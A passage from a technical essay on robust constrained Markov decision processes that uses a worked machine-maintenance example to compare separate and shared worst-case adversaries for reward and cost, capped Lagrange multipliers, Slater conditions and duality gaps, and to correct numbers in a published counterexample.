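For the machine, H = 2 and B = 10 give a limit of 0.2, or 0.027 with the sharper version. We can also solve the problem exactly. For x between 8/57 and 8/19, the machine with q = 0.75 is within budget and scores 16/(8 + 3x), which falls as x rises. The machine with q = 0.25 is over budget, and its score of 19 − 144/(8 + x) rises with x. Models in between never score below both of these. The owner maximises the lower of the two scores, which means making them equal:

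57x² + 160x − 64 = 0, so x ≈ 0.355

The wear at q = 0.25 is then 16/8.355 ≈ 1.915. The policy is over budget by 0.015.

Repeating the calculation for other caps shows how the policy changes.

| Cap B | Chosen x | Robust return | Robust cost | Limit on the excess, H/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.213 | 1.852 | 1.948 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.355 | 1.765 | 1.915 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.414 | 1.731 | 1.902 | 0.02 |
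| No cap | 0.421 | 1.727 | 1.900 | 0 |

For any B above 1, the equation for x is 5.7x² + (12.8 + 32/B)x − 6.4 = 0. As B falls towards 1, the solution approaches 8/57, the answer from the reward-worst formulation. As B grows, the solution approaches 8/19, the answer from separate adversaries, but the 32/B term keeps it below 8/19 for every finite B.

No finite penalty is enough, as the safe policy x = 8/19 shows. Its lowest score is 1.727, at q = 0.75. The model in which the budget binds, q = 0.25, scores 1.9, because a machine that rarely rests also earns well. If the owner rests the machine slightly less, earnings at q = 0.75 rise. The penalty lowers the score at q = 0.25, but if the violation is small enough, that score stays above the one at q = 0.75, and the adversary still chooses q = 0.75. The worst-case score therefore rises even though the policy exceeds the budget at q = 0.25.

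Separate adversaries with the same kind of penalty behave differently. The score is

16/(8 + 3x) − B · max( 0, 16/(8 + x) − 1.9 )

and the penalty comes straight off the robust return, whichever model causes it. Once B exceeds 300/121 ≈ 2.48, lowering x slightly from 8/19 loses more in penalty than it gains in earnings. The only remaining rival is never trying to rest, x = 0, which scores 2 − 0.1B. That matches 19/11 at B = 30/11 ≈ 2.73 and falls below it for any larger B. From there on, the penalised problem has exactly the same solution as the constrained one. So capping λ, which does no harm here with two adversaries, costs the shared adversary its exact guarantee.

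Ganguly and colleagues let λ grow with the number of training episodes, so H/λ goes to zero in the long run. But λ can grow only so fast, because it also enters the constant in their bound on lost return. At the values of λ used in practice, H/λ can be a loose bound on how far the cost exceeds the budget. In their experiment on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the return approaches 500, the budget is 30 and λ is 30. With H taken as 500, the bound would allow the cost to exceed the budget by almost 17, but the recorded costs stay under the budget.

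Their theorem also measures violation in a particular way. It adds up the shortfall in each episode under the opponent that the algorithm selected, and that opponent minimises the penalised return. It need not be the worst opponent for the constraint. The machine shows what can go wrong. With B = 10 and x = 0.4, the adversary selects q = 0.75, where the wear is 1.739, and the recorded violation is zero. At q = 0.25 the same policy wears the machine by 1.905. (The measure is strict in another respect: it counts only the positive shortfalls, so a very safe episode cannot cancel an unsafe one.)

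### A safe policy for each model, or one safe policy for all

All of this assumes that some policy keeps to the budget in every model. Proofs in this area usually assume a little more, a version of Slater's condition, which requires a policy with some budget to spare. With an uncertain model there are two ways to read that requirement:

- For every P in U, there is a policy π with J_c(π,P) < b.
- There is a policy π such that, for every P in U, J_c(π,P) < b.

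The second version is a stronger requirement because one policy has to work for every plausible model, whereas the first lets the policy depend on the model.

Consider a robot that must go left or right, with a cost budget of 0.4. In model A, going left has cost 0 and going right has cost 1. In model B, the costs are swapped. Each model has a policy with zero cost, so an assumption in the first form is satisfied. But if the robot doesn't know the model and goes left with probability p, its expected cost is 1 − p in A and p in B. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so no policy stays within the budget in both models, and the robust problem has no solution.

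The example depends on U containing only two models. If U also contains the mixtures of A and B, one of them is a model in which each corridor is dangerous half the time. No policy is safe in that model, so the first condition fails too. In general, with a single constraint and a closed, convex, rectangular set of models, the minimum over policies and the maximum over models can be swapped, so the two conditions are equivalent.

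With a second constraint, even in a convex rectangular set, each model can have a policy that satisfies both constraints while no single policy satisfies them in every model. Suppose the machine's owner also has to limit the discounted time spent at rest to 0.25. Running and resting time add up to 2, so the running time, which equals the wear, has to lie between 1.75 and 1.9. An owner who knew q could always choose an x that achieves this. For example, x = 0.45 gives 1.893 when q = 0.25, and x = 0.2 gives 1.860 when q = 0.75. An owner who doesn't know q needs x ≥ 8/19 ≈ 0.421 to limit the wear at q = 0.25 and x ≤ 8/21 ≈ 0.381 to limit the rest at q = 0.75, and no x satisfies both.

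In the same example, each constraint needs its own worst case because wear is highest at q = 0.25 and resting time is highest at q = 0.75. An owner who tested both budgets at q = 0.25 would approve x = 8/19, expecting a resting time of 0.1, but the actual resting time could be 0.273.

Bossens and Nitanda adopt the stronger condition. Their assumption, stated the same way formally and in prose, is that a single policy is under budget by at least a single slack ζ > 0 for every constraint and every model. They describe this as slightly more restrictive than the condition for a known model, and they use it partly to ensure that each constrained MDP in the set has no duality gap when solved by itself. The weaker condition is enough for that purpose, but guaranteeing the constraints for every model requires one policy that satisfies them under all the models.

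They also argue that requiring some slack is a mild condition, since a policy that exactly meets the budget can almost surely be improved on by a small amount. The machine has one exception, at b = 16/9, where the policy x = 1 exactly meets the budget at q = 0.25 and no policy does better. Any slightly larger budget restores the slack. For example, at b = 1.9 the slack is 1.9 − 16/9 = 11/90 ≈ 0.122.

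Besides its use in proofs, the slack can turn the approximate guarantee of a capped multiplier into an exact one. If the excess is at most H/B, the owner can aim for a budget of b − H/B and still stay within b in every model. This requires some policy to meet the tighter budget in every model, so ζ must be at least H/B. For the machine, B must be at least 180/11 ≈ 16.4. With B = 100, the owner aims for 1.88 and gets x ≈ 0.502, a robust cost of 1.882 and a robust return of 1.683. Separate adversaries achieve a robust return of 1.727, so the safety margin lowers the return by about 0.044.

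The calculation also suggests how large B should be in Bossens and Nitanda's setting. Their costs lie between −1 and 1 at each step, so the objective can vary by at most 2/(1 − γ), which replaces H. They mention 2/((1 − γ)ζ) as the usual limit on multipliers in related algorithms. At that value, the bound on the excess equals the slack, ζ. They expect their own limit may be far higher, and by this argument it should be.

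### What the promise leaves open

Even the right formulation guarantees only that the expected cost J_c stays within budget in every plausible model. J_c is an average over runs, so a single run can still go over budget in a model where the average does not.

For the machine, this can happen in most runs. The maximum wear is 2, and a rest saves 0.5 at step 1, 0.25 at step 2 and 0.125 at step 3. Without a rest in these three steps, later rests can save at most 1/12 ≈ 0.083 in total, so the wear ends up above 1.9. Under x = 8/19 and q = 0.25, each attempt leads to rest with probability 2/19, so the chance of three failures is (17/19)³ ≈ 0.72. The policy's expected wear meets the budget in every model, but 72% of runs exceed the budget in this one, and 32% do even at q = 0.75. Constraining the expected total is therefore unsuitable when every run must stay within the limit, as with a battery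 that must not run out on any flight.

The promise also says nothing about models outside U. If the true q were 0.2, the policy x = 8/19 would wear the machine by 1.919. How likely that is depends on how the set was built. Bossens uses a set that admits, for each state and action, every distribution within a distance α of the observed frequencies, where the distance adds up the absolute differences in probability. The radius is

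α(s,a) = √( (2/n) · ln( 2^S · S · A / δ ) )

where n is the number of times that the state-action pair appears in the data, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance of error. Each pair's true distribution lies outside its own set with probability at most δ/(SA). Adding these up over all SA pairs leaves a probability of at least 1 − δ that the whole true model is in U.

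The machine has S = A = 2. Suppose the owner has recorded 48 attempts to rest it, half of them successful, and sets δ = 0.05. Then α ≈ 0.49. A change in q alters two probabilities by the same amount, so q lies within α/2 ≈ 0.245 of 0.5, almost exactly the range used here. Halving the width of that range would take four times as many records. The full guarantee is then that, with 95% confidence, the expected wear is at most 1.9.

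Ganguly and colleagues raise a different doubt about U. They consider a fixed set of models around a nominal one inadequate for capturing how other drivers react to what a car does. A guarantee for all P in U partly addresses this, because it also covers an environment that chooses P after seeing the policy, as long as each possible reaction corresponds to a model in U. Making U that wide is difficult, and a set estimated from records of how drivers responded to an earlier policy may well be too narrow.

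Finally, the guarantee applies to the exact solution of the problem, but algorithms find approximate ones. Sun and colleagues bound how far each policy during training can violate the constraint in any model in the set, which is weaker than proving that it never does. Bossens and Nitanda bound the shortfall in their objective, averaged over all the policies the algorithm produces. If that average is at most ε, then by the argument for the capped multiplier, the worst-case excess averaged over the same policies is at most (H + ε)/B. Any particular policy from the run, including the last one, may exceed the budget by more than that, so it needs to be tested on its own cost-worst model before use.

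## Is it too conservative to give reward and cost separate worst cases?

Separate adversaries guarantee the constraint, but critics say they lead to too much caution. People may call a robust policy conservative because the budget test rules out too many policies, because the guaranteed return and cost never occur together, or because the uncertainty set contains models that nobody should worry about. Merging the two adversaries into one is the right remedy in only some of these cases.

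### Ruling out policies

The machine's owner has a wear budget of 1.9 and can test it on three different models:

| Budget tested at | Allowed policies | Return at q = 0.5 of the least restful allowed policy | Its highest wear over U |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.75 (reward-worst) | x ≥ 0.140 | 1.932 | 1.966 |
| q = 0.5 (nominal) | x ≥ 0.211 | 1.900 | 1.949 |
| q = 0.25 (cost-worst) | x ≥ 0.421 | 1.810 | 1.900 |

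If q is 0.5, an owner who knew this would earn 1.900, while one who guarded against every plausible q would earn 1.810, about 5% less.

That is a real loss, but the test is no stricter than it must be to guarantee that wear stays within budget on every plausible machine. Every x below 8/19 exceeds the budget at q = 0.25, so allowing any of these policies would break that guarantee. An owner who finds the loss too large has to accept a weaker guarantee, raise the budget or learn more about q.

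### Two bounds that no machine meets at once

For x = 8/19, the guaranteed return of 1.727 and the guaranteed cost of 1.9 never occur on the same machine. Bossens and Nitanda object to this kind of mismatch and ask for a single plausible transition kernel.

Each number in the pair is a tight bound, although the pair would be wrong as a forecast. A machine with q = 0.75 earns exactly 1.727, and one with q = 0.25 wears by exactly 1.9. If the owner promised more earnings or less wear from this policy, the promise would be false for one of these machines, which may well be the real one. Changing x doesn't strengthen the guarantee either, since a smaller x breaks the budget and a larger x lowers the guaranteed earnings.

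With hard limits, it therefore doesn't matter that the two extremes come from different models. But the bounds don't show that earnings and wear move together, so an owner who cares about that has to analyze them jointly.

Worst-case objectives can also waste return for a reason unrelated to the number of adversaries. Grand-Clément gives an example with two models in which the best worst-case return is 1. Several policies achieve it, and the worst-case criterion ranks them equally, although their returns in the other model range from 1 to 2. Choosing the one with the highest total return over both models keeps the full guarantee. The owner of a constrained system can similarly choose the policy with the highest nominal return among those that meet the budget and achieve the best robust return.

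### When cost is a price

Suppose now that wear has no limit, but each unit of it costs the owner λ in repairs. The owner wants the best worst-case profit, and for a given policy this is

min over P in U of [ J_r(π,P) − λ J_c(π,P) ]

This is a weighted sum, so reward and cost need a shared adversary. With λ = 1, the profit is zero for every policy and every q, but for x = 8/19 the separate worst cases combine to 19/11 − 19/10 ≈ −0.173. The objection by Bossens and Nitanda is correct here.

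The error always goes in the same direction:

min over P of [ J_r(π,P) − λ J_c(π,P) ] ≥ [ min over P of J_r(π,P) ] − λ [ max over P′ of J_c(π,P′) ]

In any single model, the return is at least the robust return and the cost is at most the robust cost. So for λ > 0, the model's return minus λ times its cost is at least the robust return minus λ times the robust cost, and the two are equal only if that model attains both the worst-case return and the worst-case cost.

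It might seem harmless to underestimate profit, as long as the same policy comes out on top. But the size of the error depends on the policy. Set the price at λ = 1.1, so that running the machine loses 0.1 for each unit earned:

| Policy | True worst-case profit | Separate worst cases combined |
|---|---|---|
| Never try to rest (x = 0) | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| Always try to rest (x = 1) | −0.178 | −0.501 |

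The owner should rest the machine as often as possible (x = 1), because it loses money whenever it runs. The separate calculation is too cautious and recommends never resting it (x = 0), which gives a larger guaranteed loss. The result doesn't depend on q when x = 0, but it depends heavily on q when x = 1, and there the separate calculation overcounts by combining the low earnings of one machine with the high repair bill of another. Resting pays as soon as λ exceeds 1, but the separate calculation doesn't recommend it until λ exceeds 27/11 ≈ 2.45.

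(The same sum appears in the Lagrangian with separate adversaries. There λ is a device for enforcing a budget, and nobody pays it.)

Ratios have the same problem. Wear per unit of earnings is 1 on every machine, but dividing the separate bounds gives 1.9/1.727 = 1.1.

### Comparing a new policy with the current one

A company that already has a working policy may want a new one that is guaranteed to do at least as well. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, study this problem for a decision-maker with limited data and a known bound on the error of each estimated transition distribution. The usual test compares the new policy's lowest return with the highest return of the current policy, π_B:

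min over P of J_r(π,P) ≥ max over P′ of J_r(π_B,P′)

With enough uncertainty, the current policy fails this test against itself. Petrik and colleagues instead evaluate both policies in the same model and maximise the guaranteed improvement:

max over π of min over P in U of [ J_r(π,P) − J_r(π_B,P) ]

Their example has one state with known transitions and another with very uncertain ones. The better policy earns 1 more than the current policy in the known state. Both policies do the same thing in the uncertain state, where the outcome may be very good or very bad. The better policy therefore returns 11 or −9, and the current one 10 or −10. The usual test compares the better policy's worst return, −9, with the current policy's best, 10, so it rejects the better policy even though that policy returns 1 more under either outcome.

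Sharing the model makes the calculation harder. With a rectangular set, finding the worst model for one policy means solving an ordinary MDP. Here the adversary has to find one model that is bad for the new policy and good for the current one, and a choice that helps with one aim may hinder the other. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. They approximate it by assuming that the transitions under the current policy are known exactly, since the data usually come from running that policy. The current policy's return is then constant, which leaves a standard robust MDP. In their simulation of customers using a website, this approximation did much better than the usual test when data were scarce. The resulting policy matched the current one where the model was poor and departed from it where the model was good.

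A constraint can also contain a comparison. Suppose the owner currently uses x = 1/2 and wants a new policy that never causes more wear than this one. In every model, any x ≥ 1/2 meets this requirement. But if the two policies are given separate worst cases, the new policy must satisfy 16/(8 + x) ≤ 32/19, which requires x ≥ 1.5. Since x is a probability, no policy can satisfy this, even one that always tries to rest.

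So the wear of both policies must be computed under the same model, but the owner's earnings target still has its own worst-case model. All quantities in one inequality must come from the same model, and each inequality that must hold under every model has its own worst case. A budget constraint with a fixed limit contains only one uncertain quantity, so separate adversaries are exact there.

### The same choice with several objectives

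Researchers in robust multi-objective optimisation, which deals with several uncertain objectives at once, also disagree about what "worst case" should mean. *Min-ordering and max-ordering scalarization methods for multi-objective robust optimization* (Schmidt, Schöbel and Thom, 2018) compares the two most common definitions. The first takes the worst value of each objective independently, so a single "worst point" represents each solution. The second, from *Minmax robustness for multi-objective optimization problems* (Ehrgott, Ide and Schöbel, 2014), keeps the whole set of a solution's possible outcomes, one for each scenario. Under this definition, a solution beats another only if each of its possible outcomes improves on some possible outcome of the other.

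Schmidt and colleagues illustrate the difference with three solutions and two scenarios. Both objectives are to be minimised:

| Solution | Outcome in scenario 1 | Outcome in scenario 2 | Worst point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| B | (0.5, 4) | (4, 0.5) | (4, 4) |
| C | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |

A beats B and C if we compare worst points, but no solution beats another if we compare sets of outcomes, because B and C always do better than A in one of the objectives. Neither B nor C can reach its worst point. The two objectives of C add up to 4 in both scenarios, but they add up to 6 at its worst point. This is the same overcounting as in the owner's repair bill.

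But if the second objective has a hard limit of 2, only A is acceptable, because B and C break the limit in scenario 1 and their good results in the first objective can't make up for that. The two definitions of efficiency also correspond to different methods, which can give different answers. Schmidt and colleagues report that minimising one objective while limiting the others always finds solutions that are efficient under the worst-point definition, at least in the weak sense that no other solution is strictly better in every objective. Minimising a weighted sum finds solutions that are efficient under the set-based definition.

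*Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, 2017) studies a problem closer to the robust constrained one. In an interval MDP, each transition probability is known only to lie between two limits. The policy must meet several targets at once, and by definition each target must hold for every choice of the probabilities within those limits. In the case study, a robot with noisy motion has to reach a goal among obstacles without travelling too far. When the targets are a success probability of at least 0.95 and an expected distance of at most 50, the resulting policy takes a long route through open space. With targets of 0.66 and 25, the robot has to risk a narrow passage.

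Hahn and colleagues define a separate worst case for each target, but their pseudocode uses a shared adversary. It finds the probabilities that minimise a weighted sum of the objectives, then evaluates every objective under those probabilities. This can overstate what a policy guarantees. Suppose a single step leads to target 1 or target 2, each with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. If all the weight is on target 1, the adversary gives it a probability of 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for target 2. The procedure records the pair (0.25, 0.75), although the policy guarantees only 0.25 for each target. Russel and colleagues have the same mismatch between definition and pseudocode.

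### When one model is worst for both

Sometimes the choice makes no difference. Schmidt and colleagues note that their two definitions coincide if each objective depends on its own uncertain data and these data vary independently. In an MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, this happens when the worst cases for return and cost come from different state-action pairs.

A delivery robot crosses two patches of floor, once each. On the first, it skids with probability p, which causes damage of 1. On the second, it gets stuck with probability p′, which loses a delivery worth 1. Both probabilities lie between 0.25 and 0.75, and there is no discounting. The expected return is 1 − p′ and the expected cost is p, so the robust return is 0.25 and the robust cost is 0.75.

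If the two patches are independent, the set contains a floor with p = p′ = 0.75, which is worst for both return and cost. A single adversary can choose this floor and do as much harm as two separate adversaries. An adversary that considers only the return has no reason to choose a high p, so it must break ties in favour of the higher cost. If one unknown slipperiness determines both probabilities, with p′ = 1 − p, the set no longer contains this floor. The return and the cost then both equal p, as on the machine. The separate bounds of 0.25 on the return and 0.75 on the cost are still tight, but they are reached on different floors, with p = 0.25 and p = 0.75.

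One model can also be worst for both reward and cost when a state has low reward and high cost. Suppose a machine never rests, earns 1 per step while it works, and breaks down for good with an unknown probability p of at most 0.2 per step. Once broken, it earns nothing and leaks oil at a cost of 1 per step. With γ = 0.5, its return is 2/(1 + p) and its cost is 2p/(1 + p). Both are worst at p = 0.2, where they equal 1.667 and 0.333, so every adversary picks the same model.

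Zhang and colleagues assume a state of this kind, a "fail state" that the system never leaves, with no reward and with every constraint violated. In their uncertainty set, the nominal model determines the next state with probability 1 − β, and the adversary may choose it with probability β. The adversary's best choice is always the fail state, both for reducing the return and for violating a constraint. The same model is therefore worst for both reward and cost under every policy, and the robust calculation becomes an ordinary one with the discount factor reduced from γ to γ(1 − β).

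They regard the assumption as common in practice, because simulators and real systems often have an end state of this kind. But it matters whether the cost continues after a failure. If the broken machine leaks nothing and the cost is the wear from running, a breakdown stops the wear as well as the earnings. The return and the total cost are then both 2/(1 + p), so the worst case for the return is still p = 0.2, but the worst case for the budget is p = 0. A simulator that ends the episode after a crash and assigns no cost to it can have the same effect.

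### Models that don't belong in the set

Rectangular sets can also add caution, however many adversaries there are. In the robot example, if skidding and getting stuck each cause damage of 1 and one slipperiness determines both probabilities, the expected damage is p + (1 − p) = 1 on every floor. To make the set rectangular, the modeller has to let the two probabilities vary independently, which adds a floor where both probabilities are 0.75 and the expected damage is 1.5. With a budget of 1.2, the robot's policy then fails the test even though it is safe on every floor that can exist.

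Each of the machine's two bounds came from a model that could be the true one, whereas the figure of 1.5 comes from a floor that can't exist. A shared adversary that attacks the cost would choose the same floor. Using one model for reward and cost makes them consistent with each other, but that model can still be implausible if the set it comes from includes implausible models.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that (s,a)-rectangular sets can produce overly conservative policies, which is why researchers have proposed weaker conditions. With an s-rectangular set, for example, Varagapriya can restrict all the deviations in a state jointly, say to an ellipsoid, so they can't all be extreme at once. This wouldn't help the robot, because its two patches are different states.

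Another option is an r-rectangular set, in which each transition distribution is a known mixture of r unknown ones. The same unknown distribution can appear in the mixtures for many states, which links those states. Yet Grand-Clément shows that if rewards don't depend on the next state, the robust return is the same as if the adversary could choose separately for each state and action among the distributions that the set allows there. This is because the adversary does the most harm by making each unknown distribution lead to low-value states, wherever that distribution appears. A link makes the worst case less severe only if it forces the adversary into a trade-off, as slipperiness does when it makes skidding more likely and getting stuck less likely.

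A set can also be too large because its limits are too wide. If the machine's owner could narrow the range of q to between 0.4 and 0.6, a budget of 1.9 would require only x ≥ 5/19 ≈ 0.263. The guaranteed return would rise from 1.727 to 1.854, with the same two adversaries and the same guarantee on wear. Bossens and Nitanda note that tighter sets allow better policies, as long as the sets still contain the true model.

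The range for q may be wider than a single bound needs. The wear bound fails only if q is below 0.25, and the earnings bound fails only if q is above 0.75. If the range misses the true q 5% of the time, equally often on each side, each bound on its own holds 97.5% of the time. An owner who needs 95% confidence only in the wear bound could raise the lower limit for q and rest the machine less.

A more drastic step is to stop requiring protection against every model in the set. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it assumes the environment is adversarial, and describes less conservative methods that optimise an average over a quantile of the plausible models. These methods can recover some of the lost return, but a policy that meets the budget on average over some of the models may exceed it in the true one.

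## What does the choice do to Lagrangian duality?

Many algorithms choose the multiplier λ before the policy, which is the wrong order for the constrained problem. The order makes no difference in a single known model, but it can cause an error when the model is uncertain. This error is at least as large when return and cost share an adversary as when each has its own.

Write L(π,λ) for the Lagrangian of a policy once the adversary, or the pair of adversaries, has responded. The two orders give two values:

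primal = max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π,λ)

dual = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π,λ)

The primal value is the best robust return within the budget. Weak duality means the dual value is never lower, because a multiplier chosen after the policy can lower the Lagrangian at least as much as one chosen before it. The duality gap is the dual value minus the primal value, and strong duality means the gap is zero.

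### Why one known model leaves no gap

The standard proof replaces a policy with its occupancy measure d(s,a), the discounted frequencies of state-action pairs, which are also the variables in the linear programming formulation. Return and cost are both linear in d: J_r = Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) and J_c = Σ d(s,a) c(s,a).

In a known model, the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set. If we average the measures of two policies, the result d is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy that takes action a in state s with probability d(s,a) / Σ_a′ d(s,a′).

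Kitamura and colleagues set out the rest of the argument. For a fixed λ, return and cost combine into a single reward, r − λ(c − (1−γ)b), so the Lagrangian is linear in d. For a fixed d, it is linear in λ. Sion's minimax theorem then allows the maximum and minimum to change places. (The theorem needs a function that is concave in what one side chooses and convex in what the other side chooses, and linear functions are both.)

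Suppose the machine's owner knows that q = 0.5. She could toss a coin at the start to choose between never trying to rest (x = 0) and always trying (x = 1). The expected running time is then (2 + 1.6)/2 = 1.8. The single policy x = 4/9 also gives 1.8, so she gains nothing from the coin. With a budget of 1.9, the primal and dual values are both 1.9.

### Where the proof breaks

If the owner doesn't know q, no single x can replace the coin toss. The toss has the same running time as x = 8/17 at q = 0.25 but the same as x = 8/19 at q = 0.75, and separate adversaries use both models at once.

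The toss is also better than x = 8/19, the best single policy at b = 1.9. Both have a robust return of 19/11 ≈ 1.727, but the toss has a robust cost of 17/9 ≈ 1.889, which is below the budget.

We can see the same thing by varying the budget. For b between 16/9 and 2, the best robust return of a single policy is

v*(b) = b/(3 − b)

This curve bends upwards, so a straight line between two of its points lies above it. The usual proof of strong duality needs the best value to be a concave function of the budget. Ma and colleagues call this the Fenchel–Moreau condition and report that model uncertainty breaks it. The dual value is the height of the lowest concave curve on or above v*. Here, that curve is the straight line joining the two ends of v*.

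Researchers give two reasons for the failure. The first is that the worst model differs between policies. Wang and colleagues prove that the occupancy measures of policies, each taken in its own worst model, can form a non-convex set, and Ganguly and colleagues, in their work on iteration complexity, also attribute the gap to this difference between policies. The second reason, given by Kitamura and colleagues, is that a return from one model and a cost from another no longer combine into a single reward.

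Only the second reason applies to the machine. For every policy, the reward-worst model is q = 0.75 and the cost-worst model is q = 0.25, so each set of worst-case occupancy measures is convex on its own, but there is still a duality gap. Showing that the worst model is the same for all policies is therefore not enough to repair the proof, unless it is also the same for return and cost.

### A shared adversary gives a looser bound

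For a fixed λ, the two Lagrangians are

separate: L_sep(π,λ) = min over P of J_r(π,P) − λ ( max over P′ of J_c(π,P′) − b )

shared: L_sh(π,λ) = min over P of [ J_r(π,P) − λ ( J_c(π,P) − b ) ]

A single model can't do more harm than the two worst cases combined, so L_sep ≤ L_sh for every policy and every λ. Taking the maximum over policies and then the minimum over λ preserves the inequality. Together with weak duality, this gives

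primal ≤ separate dual ≤ shared dual

Both formulations have the same primal value, as long as λ has no upper limit. Sharing the adversary can therefore never tighten the bound.

For the machine with b = 1.9, the separate Lagrangian is

16/(8 + 3x) − λ ( 16/(8 + x) − 1.9 )

As x goes from 0 to 1, this expression only rises, only falls, or falls and then rises, so its maximum is at one of the endpoints. The expression equals 2 − 0.1λ at x = 0 and 16/11 + 11λ/90 at x = 1. The larger of these two values is smallest when they are equal, at λ = 27/11.

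The shared Lagrangian is the minimum over q of (1 − λ)v + 1.9λ, where v is the common value of earnings and wear. When λ < 1, the owner's best choice is x = 0, which gives 2 − 0.1λ. When λ > 1, her best choice is x = 1, which gives 16/9 + 11λ/90. The two lines meet at λ = 1.

| | Multiplier | Value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal | | 19/11 ≈ 1.727 | |
| Separate dual | 27/11 ≈ 2.45 | 193/110 ≈ 1.755 | 3/110 ≈ 0.027 |
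| Shared dual | 1 | 1.9 | 19/110 ≈ 0.173 |

The shared gap is more than six times as large as the separate gap. But even the separate gap matters for an algorithm that searches for the right policy by finding the right multiplier. The policy x = 8/19 uses the whole budget, so its separate Lagrangian is 19/11 ≈ 1.727 at every λ, and some other policy always reaches at least 1.755. At λ = 300/121 ≈ 2.48, x = 8/19 minimizes the separate Lagrangian, so an algorithm that climbs the Lagrangian at that λ would move away from the correct policy.

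### What the shared bound measures

The shared dual value is exactly 1.9, the same as for an owner who knows q, because model uncertainty alone creates no gap between the two when there is no constraint. Grand-Clément proves that for a compact (s,a)-rectangular set, the best worst-case return is the same whether the adversary picks the model before or after the decision-maker picks the policy. The adversary can minimise separately at each state and action, so it does not need to adapt to the policy.

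For a fixed λ, the shared Lagrangian is an ordinary robust return with reward r − λc, plus the constant λb. Grand-Clément's result therefore applies to it, and the model can move ahead of the policy:

shared dual = min over λ of min over P of max over π of [ J_r(π,P) − λ ( J_c(π,P) − b ) ]

Two minimisations in a row can change places. What then remains inside the minimum over P is the dual of a constrained problem in a known model, which has no gap if every model has a policy with some budget to spare. So, for these sets,

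shared dual = min over P in U of ( best return within the budget when P is known )

This is the guaranteed return of an owner who learns the model before choosing her policy. The shared duality gap is how much of that return she loses if she must choose without knowing the model. On the machine, an informed owner always earns 1.9, because for any q in the range she can pick the x that exactly uses up the budget.

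The shared dual value can also be finite when the problem has no solution, which is much worse than a loose bound. Suppose the owner must again limit the resting time as well as the wear, this time to 0.24, so that no single x meets both limits for every q. With separate adversaries and a multiplier for each constraint, the dual value is −∞, as it should be. The shared dual value is still 1.9, because an owner who knew q could meet both limits.

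### The multiplier's side of the problem

For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ when reward and cost have separate adversaries. When they share one, each model gives its own line and the adversary picks the lowest at each λ, so the Lagrangian is concave in λ.

When x = 1/4 and b = 1.9, the model with q = 0.75 gives the line 1.829 + 0.071λ and the one with q = 0.25 gives 1.939 − 0.039λ. The lower of the two rises until λ = 1 and then falls, so its minimum is at λ = 0 if the cap on λ is below about 2.81 and at the cap if it is higher. Descent in small steps can lead to the wrong end. From λ = 0.9 it leads to λ = 0, even if the cap is 100 and the Lagrangian at λ = 100 is about −2.

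The shared dual function is the maximum of these concave functions over all policies, and it need not be convex. It is convex for the full machine, but not if the controls only allow x between 1/4 and 1/2. In that case, it equals 1.829 + 0.071λ up to λ = 1 and 1.882 + 0.018λ after that. Its slope drops at λ = 1, which can't happen in a convex function. The separate dual function is always convex in λ because it is a maximum of straight lines. Any local minimum over λ is therefore global, which isn't guaranteed with a shared adversary.

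### What training would report

Consider an algorithm that plays the best policy against the Lagrangian adversary at the current λ, records return and wear in the adversary's model, and then raises λ by the excess of wear over budget. Starting from λ = 0.95, it goes as follows:

| Round | λ | Policy | Adversary's q | Recorded return and wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | x = 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
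| 2 | 1.050 | x = 1 | 0.25 | 1.778 |
| 3 | 0.928 | x = 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.028 | x = 1 | 0.25 | 1.778 |

The value of q has no effect at x = 0. The multiplier stays near 1, so the overspending of 0.1 and the savings of 0.122 must cancel in the long run. This happens when the algorithm plays x = 0 in 55% of rounds and x = 1 in 45%. The average recorded wear and return are then both 1.9, which puts wear exactly on budget.

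The wear figure is right, but the return figure is not a robust return. Training always scored x = 1 at q = 0.25, where it earns 1.778, while at q = 0.75 it earns only 1.455. If the owner deploys the result as a lottery over the two policies, its robust return is

0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 16/11 = 193/110 ≈ 1.755

An algorithm with separate adversaries ends up with the same lottery, although its multiplier hovers around 27/11 instead of 1. It records 1.455 as the return of x = 1, so it reports 1.755 for the lottery, which is what the lottery guarantees. In this example, sharing the adversary changes the return the owner believes she is getting but not the return she gets.

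Bossens and Nitanda's algorithm takes small, regularised steps instead of jumping to the best policy, so its path would look different. But the average of the scores during training still mixes different models and isn't a guarantee about any fixed model.

### The published counterexample

Wang and colleagues showed only that the usual proof fails, which left open whether a duality gap can occur. Ma and colleagues tried to settle this with the two-state process behind the machine. Their theorem is correct, but the numbers they give for it are wrong.

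Their constraint requires a worst-case discounted resting time of at least ρ, which for the machine is a wear budget of b = 2 − ρ. They set ρ = 1, but the most that any policy can guarantee is 2/9, with x = 1 and q = 0.25. Even a machine that rested every second step, the most this process allows, would have a discounted resting time of only 2/3. No policy can therefore meet the constraint, and their formula for the optimal policy gives an impossible probability of 8.

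The same problem affects the other formulas. At ρ = 1, they give a primal value of 1/2 and a dual value of −5/11, hence the stated gap of 21/22. But weak duality doesn't allow the primal value to exceed the dual value. The dual formula assumes that the dual function is smallest at λ = 27/11, where the lines for x = 0 and x = 1 cross. Both lines slope downwards (2 − λ and 16/11 − 7λ/9), so the dual function has no minimum. The correct primal and dual values are both −∞, the conventional value of a problem with no solution.

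A feasible threshold fixes the example. With ρ = 0.1, the same formulas give 19/11 and 193/110, as in the table above, a gap of 3/110. There is a gap for every ρ strictly between 0 and 2/9, so strong duality does not hold in general for separate adversaries. The version of the paper reviewed on OpenReview still has ρ = 1 and 21/22 in both the main text and the proof.

Ma and colleagues use the result to argue for methods without Lagrange multipliers. They concede that a primal-dual algorithm may still converge to the global optimum despite a duality gap.

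### Lotteries over policies

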